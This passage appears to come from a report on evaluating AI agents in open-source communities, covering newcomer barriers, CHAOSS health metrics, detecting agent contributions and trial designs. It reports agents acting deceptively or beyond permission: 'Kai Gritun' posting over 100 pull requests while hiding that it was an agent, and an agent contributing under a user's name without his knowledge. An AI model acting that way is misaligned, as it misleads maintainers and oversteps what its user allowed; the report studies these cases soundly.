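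An agent can improve **documentation** by correcting an outdated page, or help a beginner find the one paragraph they need. It can also write 40 new pages that nobody reads, and too much documentation is itself one of the 15 barriers. Evaluators can check whether newcomers keep asking questions that the documentation already answers.

**Previous knowledge** is harder, because an agent can supply the missing skill or remove the need to acquire it. The best evidence is the randomised study mentioned earlier, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which 52 mostly junior developers wrote code with Trio, a Python library unfamiliar to them. Half of them had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on debugging questions. The assistant saved people about two minutes on average, which could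 easily have been chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Developers who left most of the work to it averaged below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. But they chose their own approach, so those who asked better questions may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

The experiment measured learning over a single session and did not follow anyone into a real project. Still, newcomers have to debug when a reviewer reports that their change breaks something. Beginners who cannot explain or fix their own code are likely to have long reviews, and long reviews are associated with abandonment. A project that lets an agent reply to newcomers could therefore tell the agent to explain the problem and leave the fix to them. Evaluators could then check how many newcomers revise their own pull requests after review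 and how many drop out at that point.

**Finding a way to start** involves both tasks and mentors. An agent could match a beginner to a suitable issue, as 13 of the tools in the review by Santos and colleagues already tried to do in some form. It could also take the issue itself, so evaluators should record both how many beginner tasks are open and how long each stays available.

Mentors are the scarcer resource. *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role* (Mahmoud, Nolte and Pfahl, 2023) updated the list of barriers with later research, which had found that mentors struggle to manage their time, handle many beginners at once and switch between tasks. An agent that took over routine questions could give mentors more time for each newcomer. However, according to *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, some event organisers report that unchecked AI-generated contributions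 have already moved maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing. Those contributions came from outside, so a project's own agent might do better, but only if maintainers spend the time it saves on mentoring. An evaluation should therefore also measure how maintainers use that time.

**Social interaction** is the group where a benefit and a harm can look identical in the data. An agent never loses its temper, can reply in a newcomer's own language and may be easier to approach. One experienced developer told Steinmacher and colleagues that he had once given up on a bug because he was too shy to ask for help. Someone like him might well ask an agent.

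An older version of this trade-off appears in *Overcoming Social Barriers when Contributing to Open Source Software Projects*. Steinmacher, Gerosa and colleagues built FLOSScoach, a website that gathered what newcomers needed to know, and tried it with students who kept diaries. The site guided the students and reduced their need to communicate with the project. That is a success if communication mainly brings late or rude replies. But several studies in the 2014 review found that newcomers who had more contact with established members were more likely to become lasting contributors. In one study of 133 newcomers in 40 projects, the researchers stressed the value of quickly reaching a high level of contact with core developers.

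Nobody has shown that contact with other members makes newcomers stay. Keen newcomers may both talk more and stay longer, in which case an agent could take over most of the conversation with little effect on retention. If contact does matter, an agent could gradually reduce membership even if it answers every question perfectly. A trial can help distinguish these possibilities by counting how many people each newcomer exchanges messages with in their first month. If that number falls in projects where only the agent replies, but retention holds steady, the conversations probably mattered less than they seemed to.

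## Choosing health metrics and checking that they are valid

The foundation cares about whether newcomers are becoming part of the project, which is harder to observe than how many people they exchange messages with. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that evaluators often confuse. A construct is the abstract property of interest, such as belonging. An indicator is an observable sign of it, such as contact with other members. A metric is an exact, repeatable computation, such as the number of people who comment on a newcomer's pull requests in the first 30 days.

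Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what it is meant to measure. A precisely defined metric can still have low validity. For example, a project's GitHub stars, which users award with one click, are easy to count, but they are better evidence that people have noticed the software than that they use it.

### Starting from a goal

Evaluators using the goal-question-metric approach state a goal, write questions whose answers would show whether the project is meeting it, and only then pick metrics to answer those questions. Dashboards make it easy to start with the metrics instead, because they offer dozens of ready-made numbers.

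The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that pays for maintenance of important open-source software, uses this approach because the projects it funds do such different work. *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026) describes how the agency derived metrics for five cases from contracts, project reports and interviews with maintainers. For curl, a tool for transferring data, the goal was a smaller backlog. The question was whether the funded work helped resolve accumulated bugs, and the metrics were the number of closed issues and the median time to resolve one.

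That is a close fit between goal and metric, but the fit is looser for RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby language. Its goal was a better quality of life for maintainers, and its metrics were new issues, median time to resolve an issue and median time to finish a pull request. Maintainers might resolve issues faster because their tools improved or because they had started working weekends, so faster resolution doesn't show that their lives are better. Writing the goal beside the metric at least makes this weakness easy to notice.

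The agency also discusses the metrics with the projects, since the same change can have opposite explanations. Fewer commits may mean a project is fading or that it needs less upkeep. But a project that depends on the agency's money may think the agency is using these conversations to judge its work. The foundation would have the same problem with its 60 projects.

Suppose the foundation wants newcomers to keep getting attention from people after the agent starts replying on its own. A suitable metric is the median number of hours between a newcomer opening a first pull request and another person first commenting on it, compared with the median from before the change. The foundation should count pull requests that no person ever answers as waits longer than the observation period. If it leaves them out, the median could improve when maintainers start ignoring the hardest ones.

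### What CHAOSS defines

Evaluators can usually use existing metrics. CHAOSS (Community Health Analytics in Open Source Software) is a Linux Foundation project that publishes definitions of community health metrics and software for computing them. The Sovereign Tech Agency took its metrics from the CHAOSS catalogue. Four of the CHAOSS definitions are especially relevant to agents.

**Time to first response** is the time between the creation of an issue, pull request or other item that needs attention and the first response to it. CHAOSS's *Time to First Response* tells users to exclude bots and other automated systems, and lets them count only maintainers' replies. CHAOSS's *Starter Project Health Metrics Model*, a set of four metrics for beginners, gives the example of VMware, a software company whose guideline was that a person should respond to every pull request within two business days.

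**Change request closure ratio** compares the number of pull requests closed during a period with those open during the same period. According to CHAOSS's *Change Request Closure Ratio*, a high ratio indicates that the project is keeping up. The starter model puts open requests first in the ratio, so a high number would be a bad sign.

The word "open" is ambiguous too. A project might start the month with 100 open pull requests, receive 50 more and close 40. Dividing the 40 by the 50 new requests gives 0.80, dividing by all 150 that were open at some point gives 0.27, and dividing by the 110 still open at the end gives 0.36. An evaluator therefore has to publish the formula as well as the metric's name. In every version, a rejected pull request counts as closed, so a project could improve its ratio by rejecting everything.

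**New and returning contributors** need separate definitions. CHAOSS's *New Contributors* counts people making their first contribution to a given project, which may be code, an issue or a review. CHAOSS's *Conversion Rate* covers those who become more involved. In its example from the openEuler community, people at level 0 have starred, watched or copied the project, those at level 1 have opened an issue, commented or reviewed code, and those at level 2 have had code merged. The conversion rate is the number who reach a level divided by the number at the level below. If 30 of 200 people at level 1 reach level 2, the rate is 15%.

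This differs from retention. It counts someone who comments once, gets one change merged and disappears as "converted", but not someone who returns every month to report bugs, because that person never reaches level 2. The foundation's own outcome, another contribution within six months, is closer to what it wants to know, provided it also reports the number of newcomers.

The **contributor absence factor** is the smallest number of people who together made at least half of all contributions. CHAOSS's *Contributor Absence Factor* gives the example of a project whose eight contributors made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions, or 2,475 in total. The top two made 1,433, more than half, so the factor is 2. A low factor means the project depends heavily on a few people. Developers used to call it the "bus factor", after the number of people a bus would have to hit before the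 project was in trouble.

### Four kinds of evidence that a metric is valid

These definitions help two evaluators compute the same number, but that number may not track the health of a community. Evaluators can check in four ways whether it does.

**Does the metric agree with people's own reports?** CHAOSS's *Newcomer Experience* suggests asking newcomers to rate survey statements such as "I feel welcome in the community." The foundation could send that statement to newcomers a month after their first pull request and check whether those who got a reply from a person sooner gave higher ratings. If they did not, the metric would still measure speed, but the foundation should stop calling it a measure of welcome. However, the newcomers who felt least welcome may not answer.

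Evaluators should check whether a health metric predicts later outcomes, such as which newcomers return or which projects survive. The metric should also improve on predictions based on facts they already have, such as a project's size and age, and the test should use projects that weren't used to choose the metric. Plausible metrics can fail this test. Asparouhova, who has written a book on open-source maintenance, argues that the total number of contributors does not correlate with whether a project survives. She compares two hypothetical projects with ten contributors each, one with ten regulars and the other with a single maintainer and nine people who contributed once.

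**Does the metric change for unrelated reasons?** A measure of how welcoming a community is should not change merely because it is December. CHAOSS's *Practitioner Guide* warns that holidays can look like decline. The measure also should not depend on which website people use. If a project moves beginners' questions from GitHub to a chat room, the median reply time on GitHub may rise because the easy questions are gone, even though newcomers are getting the same help as before. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues list reliance on a single platform as a common source of bias.

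A valid metric should respond when the community changes. An evaluator can test this by checking whether the metric changed after a known event, such as the loss of a busy maintainer or the start of a mentoring scheme. The response may take months to appear. The *Practitioner Guide* says that a drive to recruit contributors may take three to six months to produce a visible improvement.

Public funding offers a test of this kind. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) compared 12 repositories from four projects funded by the Sovereign Tech Agency with 62 similar repositories that the agency had not funded. Domenech Burin used those 62 to estimate how the funded repositories would have developed without the money. Commits were 144% higher than estimated and new issues 249% higher, though the uncertainty was large. She found no statistically significant effect on the number of contributors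 or closed issues.

Commits therefore respond to funding, as one would expect when an agency pays people to write code. The same funding had no detectable effect on how many people took part, so commits are not a good measure of community health. The estimated rise in closed issues, about 127%, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but that does not show that the funding had no effect on the backlog.

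### How much of this evidence exists

Researchers have proposed far more measures of health than they have tested. Linåker, Papatheocharous and Olsson (2022), in *How to characterize the health of an Open Source Software project?*, defined health as a project's capability to stay viable and maintained without interruption or weakening. They reviewed 146 papers published since 2012 and extracted 104 characteristics in 15 themes, from response time and tone to finance and popularity. Their list can help a team find characteristics it has overlooked, but inclusion did not require evidence that a characteristic predicts survival. They also noted that CHAOSS leaves users to choose among its metrics without instructions.

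Four years later, Malviya-Thakur and colleagues sorted metrics for research software into eight families and rated the evidence for each. They rate the evidence for software-quality metrics as established because researchers have studied them for decades, although some predict maintenance problems well in one setting and poorly in another. They rate the evidence for community health as only emerging, and conclude that CHAOSS metrics are "well defined" but that their relationship to project survival, contributor retention and scientific reuse "is still being established".

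That verdict is the team's judgement, not a count of metrics that passed or failed. It is based on 49 references, which the team found by starting from papers it knew and following citations. Still, it fits the conflicting results on whether quick replies keep newcomers from leaving. The review recommends asking what evidence links a metric to its construct "in contexts like ours", and using several metrics together with people's own accounts.

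### The Composite Stability Index

The Composite Stability Index is an example of how a reasonable idea can go wrong when it is turned into a metric. Destefanis and colleagues proposed it by analogy with control theory, the engineering study of how systems return to balance after a disturbance. In a software project, a disturbance might be a burst of bug reports or the loss of a contributor. The index combines four components into one score.

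*An Empirical Validation of Open Source Repository Stability Metrics* (Adejumo and Johnson, 2025) applied it to five years of data from 100 GitHub projects. Every project was at least ten years old and still active, with more than 10,000 stars and 9,000 forks (copies made by other people). Ten did not use GitHub's issue tracker.

| Component and weight | Original thresholds | Met the original thresholds | Met them after recalibration |
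|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, 30% | Standard deviation of daily commits at most half the mean | 2 of 100 | 29 of 100, using weekly commits |
| Issues, 25% | Resolution score of at least 0.3; mean resolution time of at most 14 days | 0 of 90 | 22 of 90 for the score |
| Pull requests, 25% | Merge score of at least 0.4; mean review time of at most 5 days | 0 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| Engagement, 20% | Activity score of at least 0.25; at least 15% of all users active | 86 of 100 for activity; 95 of 100 for active users | Not recalibrated |

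The daily commit criterion was never realistic. A team that makes exactly ten commits every weekday and none at weekends would fail it, because the standard deviation of its daily commits is 63% of the mean, even though its weekly total never changes.

The formula for issues has a more serious flaw. It multiplies two terms:

resolution score = (issues closed in the period ÷ all issues ever reported) × 1 ÷ (1 + mean days to resolve an issue)

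Adejumo and Johnson blame the first term, which divides the number of issues closed in the last five years by the number of issues in the project's whole history. An old project might have 30,000 issues, 9,000 of them opened in the last five years. If it closed all 9,000 and no older ones in that time, the first term would be only 0.30. The formula for pull requests contains the same error. They call it "denominator drag" and corrected it by counting only the issues and pull requests from the period under study.

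The second term would have made the projects fail anyway. A project that takes the permitted 14 days has its score multiplied by 1/15, so it cannot score above 0.07, and the threshold is 0.3. The fastest project in the sample averaged 3.5 days, which limits its score to 0.22. Pull requests have the same problem, because a project that takes the permitted five days can get a merge score of at most 0.17 and needs 0.4. The result also depends on the unit of time. If the formula used weeks instead of days, the cap for a project that takes 14 days would be 0.33, and it could pass.

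Adejumo and Johnson's recalibration also eased this second problem by replacing the mean times with medians, which a few very old issues cannot distort. With both changes, 34% of projects met the criteria for pull requests. The figures do not separate the effect of correcting the denominator from that of using medians.

A project could pass a threshold and still earn no points for it, because the index awards full marks for hitting a target and fewer for missing it in either direction. The original target for the issue score was 0.40, and scores above 0.50 earned nothing, so projects could lose points by resolving issues better. Only six of the 22 projects that passed the recalibrated issue threshold got any points for it. Adejumo and Johnson therefore set new targets from the typical values of the projects that had passed, raising the issue target to 0.62 and the engagement target from 0.35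 to 3.7.

The new targets describe popular, long-lived projects more accurately, but they are not evidence that the index predicts health, because every project in the sample was already a success. Setting the pass mark based on successful projects will make more of them pass, whatever the index measures. Adejumo and Johnson acknowledge that their findings may not apply to younger or less popular projects. They also write that engagement falls several months before developers leave. This would be useful to know, but they do not test it in any of their three research questions.

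To test the index properly, researchers would compute it for a few hundred projects of all sizes as they stood in, say, 2020, using thresholds fixed beforehand. They would then identify which projects had lost their maintainers by 2025 and check whether low scores had predicted this better than size and age alone. Until someone does that, a foundation should not use the index to decide whether an agent has harmed a project.

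### How agents can make a valid metric invalid

Even a metric that passed all these tests would need retesting once agents arrived. *chaoss metrics in 2026* (2026), a metric-by-metric critique of the catalogue, explains that counts used to be informative because each event took a person time. An issue took about ten minutes to write and a pull request took an afternoon. Fifty new pull requests were therefore decent evidence that people cared about the project, but an agent can produce that many with almost no time or effort from a person.

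Agents already contribute to the software that others rely on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages and found that the share of commits with a declared AI contribution rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures do not include undeclared use.

The four CHAOSS metrics described above go wrong in different ways:

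- **Time to first response** falls when an agent answers everything, but it can also rise through no fault of the maintainers, if outside agents file 200 issues a month where people used to file 20.
- **New contributors** can jump when one person runs several agents, each with its own account.
- **Contributor absence factor** can move even if nobody joins or leaves. Add 2,000 agent commits to CHAOSS's example, spread over five accounts, and the factor rises from 2 to 5. If all 2,000 come from one account, it stays at 2, but one of the two "people" is now an agent.
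- **Change request closure ratio** can stay the same while people get worse treatment. Suppose maintainers used to close 32 of the 40 pull requests that people opened each month, or 80%. An agent now opens 60 more, which the maintainers merge quickly, and they close only 20 of the 40 from people. The total is 80 out of 100, still 80%, but the rate for people has fallen to 50%.

A metric's meaning can also reverse. A falling pull request acceptance rate used to suggest that a project was becoming less welcoming. *chaoss metrics in 2026* points out that in a project flooded with poor AI-generated pull requests, a falling rate may mean that maintainers are doing their job, and a high rate may mean that they have given up reviewing. The Composite Stability Index would be similarly misleading, because an agent that commits a little code every day would make a project look steadier.

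CHAOSS anticipated part of this. Its starter model uses time to first response and the closure ratio only when people, not automated systems, drive most of the activity. It is less clear how often agents have distorted health metrics. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues label this kind of distortion "anticipated", meaning they expect it from how the metrics work but nobody has yet measured it at scale.

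In the foundation's trial, this problem could bias the results as well as add noise. Random assignment makes the two groups of projects similar at the start, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing what a metric means in only one group. Where the agent replies without approval, a short time to first response shows only that the agent is running, whereas in projects where a person must approve each reply, it still shows that somebody was paying attention. Comparing the groups on this metric would favour letting the agent reply without approval, even if newcomers were worse off.

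The foundation should therefore compute each metric only from people's contributions and replies, as far as it can identify them, and report the agent's activity separately. It should also send the same survey to newcomers in both groups. *chaoss metrics in 2026* lists surveys among the measures that remain most reliable, because they collect answers directly from people. If newcomers who waited equally long for a human reply feel much less welcome in the projects with the new permission, then reply time no longer reflects how projects treat newcomers, and the foundation should not rely on it to clear the agent.

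## Telling agent activity from human activity in the record

The foundation must identify which contributions came from people before it can compute any metric from people's contributions alone. If an agent goes undetected, its first pull request adds a newcomer to the count, its instant answer shortens the measured time to the first human reply, and its consistent courtesy improves the measured tone.

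Suppose a project counts 50 newcomers, and 12 of them contribute again within six months, a retention rate of 24%. If 10 of the 50 are agent accounts that never return, the real rate is 12 out of 40 people, or 30%. Including the agents understates retention by 6 points, which is more than the foundation's margin.

A trial doesn't cancel this error, even if agent accounts are equally common in both groups. If the new permission lowers true retention from 30% to 25%, the measured rate falls from 24% to 20%. A 5-point loss then looks like a 4-point loss, so a harmful permission is more likely to pass. If the agent accounts are only in the group with the new permission, a harmless permission appears to lower retention by 6 points. Agents that keep coming back raise the measured rate instead. If all 10 had returned, it would have been 44%.

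### Four cases that one "AI" flag would merge

| Case | What happens | How to count it for newcomer retention |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent account | An agent acts through an account of its own | Exclude it and report its activity separately |
| Person's account run by an agent | An agent posts under the name of a real person, who may not know | Count the person only if they take part themselves |
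| Person who used an assistant | A person decides to contribute, and AI helps with the work | Keep the person in the count |
| Rule-based bot | A program follows fixed rules, such as proposing updates to outdated components | Exclude it |

The agent whose pull request Shambaugh closed at Matplotlib had its own account and described itself as an AI, but some agents don't disclose what they are. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes one such agent, "Kai Gritun", which opened more than 100 pull requests in two weeks. Maintainers merged some of them, and the agent then emailed maintainers to ask for paid work.

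An agent can also act under a real person's name. In *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me*, kody-w (2026) describes learning from a stranger's compliment that he had contributed 338 lines to a project called Gastown. He believes that Claude Code, which he uses every day, did it on its own. This is only his account, and the dates are odd, because his copy of the project was created a day after the merge. Still, the case shows a limit of disclosure, because the pull request ended with "Generated with Claude Code", as it might have if he had planned and checked every line. A retention study would wrongly count him as a newcomer who joined and then left.

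In the public record, that case often looks the same as a person using an assistant. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 23,200 of the 33,564 pull requests from five known agents have commits that name a human as both the author and the person who applied the change. Excluding everything with a trace of AI would be a poor solution because it would remove many real beginners, and those who use AI may return more or less often than the rest.

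### What each trace misses and what it wrongly catches

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) give the fullest guide to these traces in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*. They read the documentation of dozens of agents, searched GitHub for signs of each, and kept those that matched enough agent activity without too many false matches. They expect the list to go out of date quickly.

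Account type, when present, is the most reliable sign of agent activity. GitHub gives the type "Bot" to the accounts of registered apps (*BotHawk*, 2023), and researchers keep lists of known agent accounts. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) hand-checked 92 commits matched to such accounts in each of two snapshots of public code, and every match was correct.

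Account matching can miss nearly all of an agent's activity. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories and found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own account. Adding signatures in commit messages raised the total to at least 850,157, so the account alone had revealed no more than 3.3% of the activity. This thirtyfold gap applies to Claude Code, and most other agents in the census leave mainly one kind of trace. At least one earlier study also used more than one sign. Khosravani and Mockus describe *Agentic Much?* as a study of pull requests, but it also used files and commits.

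Looking for "bot" in an account's name is a weaker version of the same method. *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots* (2020) found that this check missed more than a quarter of 527 bots and wrongly flagged about one human in 25. In a project with 100 people and five bots, it would flag roughly four people and four bots. The same paper found 78 "mixed" accounts, in which a person let a tool post under their name. Its classifier labeled 57 of them human and 21 bots, though neither label fits a mixed account. Newer studies often start with known agents and bots and count all other accounts as human, including any agents they missed. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) does this.

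**Co-author lines** are notes at the end of a commit message that credit someone besides the main author. Whom they credit depends on the tool. Yu and colleagues found that at least 99% of the co-author lines on commits by Copilot, Cursor and Devin named a human, whereas Claude Code often credited itself. An evaluator who treated all co-author lines as signs of AI, or all as signs of human help, would be wrong about at least one tool.

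Users can also turn off the signature lines that agents add to commits, and some projects instruct agents never to sign. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with signs of agent use have none in their commits, although some of those projects may have stopped using the agent. False matches are common too. Khosravani and Mockus found that 78% of message-signature matches were correct in their October 2025 snapshot and 86% in their April 2026 snapshot, excluding one tool whose search pattern had changed. Searching for authors displayed as "Claude" was much less accurate because some people are named Claude. None of the eight matches in one sample was correct, and four of eight were correct in the other.

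Many projects also "squash" a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, which can erase the agent's name. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appears in 814,522 pull requests in one large dataset but in only 843 commits in the census. Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. An evaluator therefore has to search both pull requests and commits.

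**Branch names** help identify pull requests made by agents. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and Codex starts its branch names with "codex/" by default. A GitHub search in October 2025 returned about 2.1 million matches for that prefix. But Codex users can change the prefix, as Robbes and colleagues point out in *Agentic Much?*, and a person fixing the text cursor in an editor might start a branch name with "cursor/", which could be mistaken for the Cursor agent's work. Khosravani and Mockus had a similar problem with commit messages when their first search for Codex picked up people's commits about unrelated things named "codex".

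Configuration files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md contain settings or instructions for agents. They are evidence about a project rather than a contributor, since someone can use an agent on a project without such files or write code by hand for a project that has them. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude file in the census, 63.6% also had commits that Claude had visibly signed. The rest may use Claude without a signature or not at all. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 20% of projects with agent files keep all of them out of the public repository. They excluded CONVENTIONS.md because most files with that name contain coding rules for people.

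**Disclosure text** is a plain statement that AI helped. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, examined 14,300 commits and found explicit credit to AI in 29.5% of them, ranging from 80.5% for Claude to 9.0% for Copilot. An evaluator relying on disclosure would therefore find most of the Claude commits in that sample but few of the Copilot ones. Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, which leaves out people who never mentioned AI, so the true disclosure rate is probably lower. Explicit credit also rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025, so a count of disclosed AI work could have risen steeply even if actual use had stayed level. Searches for disclosure can also produce false matches. Kraishan had to drop "ai" as a search term because it appears inside "email".

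Unusual patterns of activity can reveal agents that leave no label. *Agentic Very Much!*, by Robbes and colleagues, reports that the median commit classed as human added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. The researchers consider such a large increase implausible and suspect that agents made many of the "human" commits. They are probably right, though new projects may also have larger commits because people are building them from scratch. A shift in the median cannot identify which commits to exclude.

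Software that classifies individual contributions is less useful for telling agents from people than its test scores suggest. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a model on 41 features of pull requests, such as the length of commit messages. The model scored 97.2% at identifying which of five agents had produced a pull request, on a measure that combines missed cases and false matches. Every pull request in the test came from an agent, so the score doesn't show whether the model can distinguish agents from people. The model also identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

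Newcomers are the hardest people to classify because they have left so little activity to examine. *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code* (2020) describes three accounts with one commit each that were difficult to judge even by hand. Kai Gritun's 100 pull requests look suspicious together, but a maintainer who sees only one of them has little evidence to judge by. Evaluators should therefore check an account's activity across GitHub. They should also be cautious about treating long, tidy descriptions and emojis as signs of an agent, since a conscientious beginner may write that way or may have used AI only to improve their English.

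Maintainers' labels are weak evidence of who wrote the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed and marked most of the pull requests it examined without comment. In some other cases, the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated. The labels are still good evidence of what maintainers believed, which matters for measuring tone.

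### When detection makes the estimate worse

A fairly accurate detector can still make a retention estimate worse. In the project with 50 apparent newcomers, suppose a detector catches 8 of the 10 agents and wrongly flags 4 of the 40 people. It classifies 44 of the 50 accounts correctly, or 88%. If all four people it removes had returned, measured retention is 8 out of 38, or 21%, which is further from the true 30% than the 24% the project got without a detector. If none of the four had returned, the figure is 12 out of 38, or 32%.

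People wrongly flagged as agents may well differ from other contributors. Someone who contributes often and writes careful descriptions could be both more likely to return and more likely to look like an agent. Evaluators should therefore publish two retention figures, one excluding only confirmed agents and one excluding every suspected agent. If the permission passes with only one of these figures, the trial has not shown that the permission is safe.

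Evaluators should hand-check a random sample of the accounts they classed as human as well as those they flagged as agents, because checking only the flagged accounts reveals false alarms but not missed agents. Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 items by hand and still do not know what share of all agent activity they found.

### What an evaluator who runs the agent can record

Outside researchers have to infer what an agent did from what it left in public, but the agent's operator can record its activity directly. Robbes and colleagues note that several agents already keep detailed records of their prompts, exchanges and tool use. Codex links to these records from its pull requests, but the records require a login and are not public.

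In the foundation's trial, the software that runs the agent should automatically log every action, with:

- the time, project and account, and a link to whatever the agent posted;
- the instruction, issue or comment that prompted the action;
- the model and its settings, because public traces often omit which model an agent used;
- who approved the action, how long they took, and whether they edited it;
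- any attempt that a person blocked, and any post that someone later deleted.

Such a log could have shown whether the operator in the Matplotlib case ordered the attack, as long as the operator could not alter the log. So someone other than the agent's developer should hold a copy from the start.

The foundation should also give the agent its own account, never a maintainer's, and put the same disclosure line on everything it posts. Labels may affect how people respond. Kraishan found that commits that explicitly credited AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments, though this is only a correlation. Both groups in the trial therefore need identical labels, or the evaluators could mistake the label's effect for the permission's effect.

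Publishing the log lets other people check the result. They can compare it with GitHub's public record, look for posts missing from either, and recompute retention under their own rules. The foundation would have to remove private information first and hold back details of security flaws until maintainers have fixed them.

Evaluators can also use the log to test a detector. They can mix the agent's contributions, with labels removed, with contributions from before coding agents existed, and count how many of each the detector misclassifies. This would give the foundation an estimate of how often the detector mistakes the agent's work for a person's, and how often it does the reverse. The estimate would apply only to that agent, and people's writing may have changed since the older contributions were made.

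The foundation still cannot log agents that strangers bring to its projects, or the assistants that newcomers use at home. It should therefore ask newcomers in its survey whether they used AI, what the AI did, and whether they read the pull request before it was submitted. Some will not answer honestly, and an agent may fill in the form, so short conversations with a random sample of newcomers would be a useful check.

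## Designing a fair comparison

Even a complete log of the agent's activity covers only what happened with the agent present. To estimate the agent's effect, evaluators also need to know how many newcomers would have stayed under the old rules. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators have to infer it from the project's own past or from other projects. Every way of doing so depends on an assumption, and weaker designs depend on assumptions that are harder to believe.

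### Before and after

The simplest design compares a project before and after it gives an agent a new permission. Evaluators who use it must assume that nothing else changed in between.

Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) began *Quality Gatekeepers*, their study of code review bots, with a pilot comparing the year before two projects adopted such a bot with the year after. The bots, rule-based programs that comment on pull requests, reported how much of the code each project's automatic tests covered. The projects were Julia, a programming language, and CakePHP, a framework for building websites. After adoption, both merged more pull requests per month and rejected fewer, but took longer to merge them. In CakePHP, people also wrote more comments on each pull request.

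The bot may have caused little of this. A growing project merges more pull requests every year anyway, and its members may take longer to agree on them.

### Interrupted time series

Evaluators can allow for growth by extending the old trend. Suppose a project merges 40 pull requests in the month it adopts a bot, after adding one a month for the past year, and merges 55 a year later. In a before-and-after comparison, the bot gets credit for all 15 extra pull requests. But the old trend alone would have led to 52, so in an interrupted time series the bot gets credit for only 3. The basic model is:

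outcome = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since adoption

Here "after" is 0 before adoption and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, the sudden step at adoption is c, and the change in the trend is d. Evaluators must assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else disturbed it around the time of adoption.

In their main study, Wessel and colleagues fitted this model to 1,194 GitHub projects, with extra terms for features such as a project's size. They used a year of data on each side of adoption and left out the 30 days around it. In approximate percentages, their estimates were:

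| Monthly outcome | Step at adoption | Trend before | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | +10% | +0.4% a month | +0.8% a month |
| Pull requests closed without merging | −15% | −0.4% a month | −0.8% a month |
| Comments per merged pull request | +2% | −0.1% a month | −0.3% a month |
| Time to merge | +29% | +2.7% a month | +3.6% a month (change not significant) |

Wessel and colleagues conclude that after adopting a bot, projects merge more pull requests and their developers communicate less. The evidence on merging is clear enough, but the evidence on communication is much weaker than the conclusion suggests. Comments on merged pull requests first rose by about 2%, then fell by an extra 0.2% a month compared with the earlier trend. At that rate, they would take roughly a year to return to the level that trend predicted.

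Wessel and colleagues report no change in the time needed to accept a pull request because the trend did not change significantly, even though there was a 29% step at adoption. Evaluators should therefore decide beforehand which measure to use. A sensible choice is the gap between the actual and predicted outcomes at a fixed date, such as six months after adoption, since it includes both the step and the new trend.

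In interviews with the team, twelve developers gave reasons for the fall in comments. Several said the bot now makes repetitive requests, such as asking for a missing test, so maintainers no longer have to. That saves maintainers time, but "please add a test" may have been the first thing anyone in the project said to a beginner.

Three features of this study would be risky in a test for harm. Wessel and colleagues removed 272 projects where the bot had not commented in the last four months, and some of those may have dropped it because it annoyed people. They also adjusted the comment counts for how long pull requests stayed open. The bot may have changed that time, and adjusting for a consequence of the bot can hide part of its effect. Finally, they had no comparison group. Projects adopted the bot at different times, so a single event across GitHub is unlikely to explain the results. But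 a project that installs a test-coverage bot is probably also starting to take testing more seriously, and the model cannot separate the bot's effect from the effect of that broader effort.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison group can account for changes that affect every project. In a difference-in-differences design, evaluators measure the change in projects that adopted the agent and subtract the change over the same period in projects that did not. Here is an invented example for newcomer retention:

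| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the agent | 26% | 20% | −6 points |
| Projects that did not | 22% | 18% | −4 points |
| Difference | +4 points | +2 points | **−2 points** |

The difference-in-differences estimate is that the agent lowered retention by 2 points, because retention fell by 6 points among adopters and by 4 points among non-adopters. Comparing the adopters before and after would give an estimated loss of 6 points, while comparing the two groups only afterwards would give an estimated gain of 2.

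This estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the agent, the adopters' retention would have changed by the same amount as everyone else's, even if the groups started at different levels. The estimate also depends on whether that change is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. If retention would have fallen by the same proportion in both groups, instead of by the same number of points, the adopters would have ended at 21.3% without the agent, and its estimated effect would be −1.3 points. Evaluators should choose the measure before they see the results.

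Nobody can fully test the parallel trends assumption, because it concerns what the adopters would have done without the agent. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) describes it as untestable when all adopters start at the same time, and only partly testable when they start at different times. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed parallel trends before adoption. Data from several earlier periods help with this check. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs* (Egami and Yamauchi, 2021) shows that such data can also make the estimate more precise and allow a weaker version of the assumption.

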